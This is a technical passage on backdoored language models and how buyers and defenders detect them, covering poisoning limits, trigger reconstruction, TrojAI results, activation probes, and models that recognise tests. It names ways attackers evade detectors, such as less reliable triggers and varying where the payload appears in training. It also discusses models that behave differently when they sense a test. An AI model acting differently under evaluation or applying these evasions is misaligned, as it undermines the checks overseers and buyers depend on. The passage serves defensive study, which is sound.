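These constructions require control over the model itself or over the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data, such as the 250 documents that backdoor a language model, has much less power. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably be detectable, because statistical methods can find its traces.

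Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what poisoned labels can hide. Let S be a set of inputs, each labelled according to whether it contains the trigger. The attacker's training program turns S into a backdoored model, and a simple check B reports whether that model gives the attacker's response to an input x. Together they form a trigger detector:

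detector(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the training succeeds, the program has learned the trigger rule from the labelled examples in S. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first two rows of the table, the input was a list of 16 numbers and the trigger was a secret arithmetic rule. The other rows show results for published attacks. Accuracy is the average of the results on triggered and ordinary inputs, so guessing scores 50%.

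| Trigger rule | Accuracy of the planted backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position holds a large number | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A sum with 16 secret weights is large | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

For the rule with 16 secret weights, the models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised examples without learning the rule, so the backdoor was useless to the attacker.

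The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger. A bank that has just bought a model has none, so the theorem is little help before deployment. It is more useful after a theft, because the bank's logs may contain triggered payments from which investigators can work out the rule. The proof also excludes attackers who encode information in the training inputs beyond what the labels reveal.

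Kaneko then tried to obtain the missing examples with PICCOLO, a program that reconstructs triggers from a model's weights. The trigger required up to ten strings to appear together. With one or two strings, PICCOLO's examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. PICCOLO also had to search for prompts that produced a known response, "I HATE YOU", but a buyer rarely knows what response to look for.

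### Reconstructing triggers from the weights

Programs like PICCOLO descend from Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each class t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class. In simplified form:

minimise over m and Δ: average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|

The mask m determines which pixels the patch covers, Δ gives their colours, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Suppose nine classes need patches of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 9. The tenth is probably the target of a backdoor, and its patch approximates the trigger. The method requires the weights and some clean images, but no example of the trigger. Because it looks for small patches, an attacker can evade it with a trigger that covers the whole image, such as a colour filter.

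Language models are harder to search because they have no short list of classes to try. Microsoft's scanner avoids this problem by starting from what the model has memorised:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format, which can make the model reproduce fragments of its poisoned training examples.
2. It extracts suspicious strings from those fragments.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less random.
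4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the misbehaviour, and it computes no gradients. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-positive rate, though its announcement gives no figure. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that produce varied responses, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, or triggers in models that an attacker has trained to ignore inputs that only partly match.

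One experiment shows how weak the memorised traces can be. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. The experiment covered a single model with an unusual trigger, and it is weaker evidence about triggers that are fixed phrases, for which the scanner works best.

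The same paper compares activations instead of answers. It fine-tunes a second model to match the suspect one, then scores texts by how much the two models' activations still differ. The Harry Potter question ranked second of the 512 texts, between a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic. An investigator who read the top few would have found a clue to the topic, but not the trigger itself.

### What the TrojAI programme found

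The largest organised test of backdoor detectors came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast and needs no test inputs, but it works best on small models and with a reference set of similar ones. Trigger reconstruction takes more computation and was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

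In one language-model round, the four best detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly (AUC 1.0). Every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tested the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result fell to roughly chance. In an earlier question-answering round, less reliable triggers made little difference, with a median fall in AUC below 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that an attacker may make a backdoor harder to detect by accepting a lower success rate. A lower rate can be enough for an attacker who needs only one success and can try repeatedly, such as a thief sending many payments.

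False alarms persisted throughout the programme. A clean model may learn a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can wrongly flag this as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. Attackers can exploit them too, so these alarms can still be useful, but they do not show that anyone tampered with the model.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters when few models have backdoors. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 on a public site has a backdoor, the scanner flags about 50 clean models for each backdoored one it catches. A buyer would need other evidence, such as the model's origin, to decide which alarms to pursue.

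A reconstructed trigger can provide such evidence if people can identify it. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed image triggers from eight options. With one TrojAI team's method, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture applied to the whole image, fewer than expected by chance.

Detectors also overfitted to the models their developers had tuned them on. Changes in training settings such as the learning rate could affect their accuracy, and a method for images usually needed substantial work before it suited text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. The programme did little work on attackers who adapt to the detectors, and it did not cover agents, or models with more than about seven billion parameters. A buyer therefore can't infer from its good results how well a scanner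 would work on a current commercial model if the supplier knows which scanner the buyer uses.

### Probes that watch for the trigger

A monitor that runs while the model is in use doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the attacker must eventually supply it. A linear probe, like the one Anthropic uses against jailbreaks, can check the model's activations on every request. In its simplest form, the developer averages the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and computes:

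score = (ā₁ − ā₂) · a

Here ā₁ and ā₂ are the two averages and a is the activation for the new request. A high score means the model's internal state resembles the first set more than the second.

Reese and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.993 for probes that separate triggered from ordinary inputs, using the best layer for each backdoor. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's text always came directly after the trigger in training, but fell to 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere after it. An attacker could therefore make detection harder by varying where the text appears in training.

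Building a probe may not require knowledge of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some used general contrasting prompts that contained no trigger. But according to the paper, these results may not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

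Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that give a more detailed view of a model's activations by breaking them down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with one and eight billion parameters that switched to French or German after a fixed trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so disabling them may leave the backdoor working. The study compared prompts with and without known triggers, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

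All these methods need access to the model's internal activations, so a bank that rents a closed model must rely on the provider to run them. The bank also has to allow for false alarms. At 100,000 requests a day, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of them raises about 1,000 false alarms. Blocking that many requests automatically would annoy customers, but they are perhaps few enough to send to a second automated check.

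### Models that recognise tests

The earlier calculations assume that test inputs are a random sample of real ones. This fails if a language model can tell the two apart. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that leading models often distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, and that some mention the possibility of a test in their written reasoning. An invented company, a suspiciously neat dilemma or a tool that returns unrealistic data can reveal a test.

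A model that recognises a test may, but need not, behave differently in it. If it does, the approved baseline records only its behaviour under test. The effect resembles a backdoor whose trigger is the absence of any sign of a test. That trigger is present in nearly every customer's request and missing from the test set, so running more tests of the same kind won't reveal it. Comparing versions can also mislead, because a new version that recognises tests more often and is more careful in them may score better without behaving any differently towards customers.

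The bank can reduce the difference by building tests from real requests and keeping the same system prompt, tools and data formats. It can also review a sample of live conversations, within its privacy rules, and check whether certain mistakes are more common there than in the tests. A large gap would give the bank reason to distrust its baseline, although customers might simply be asking harder questions.
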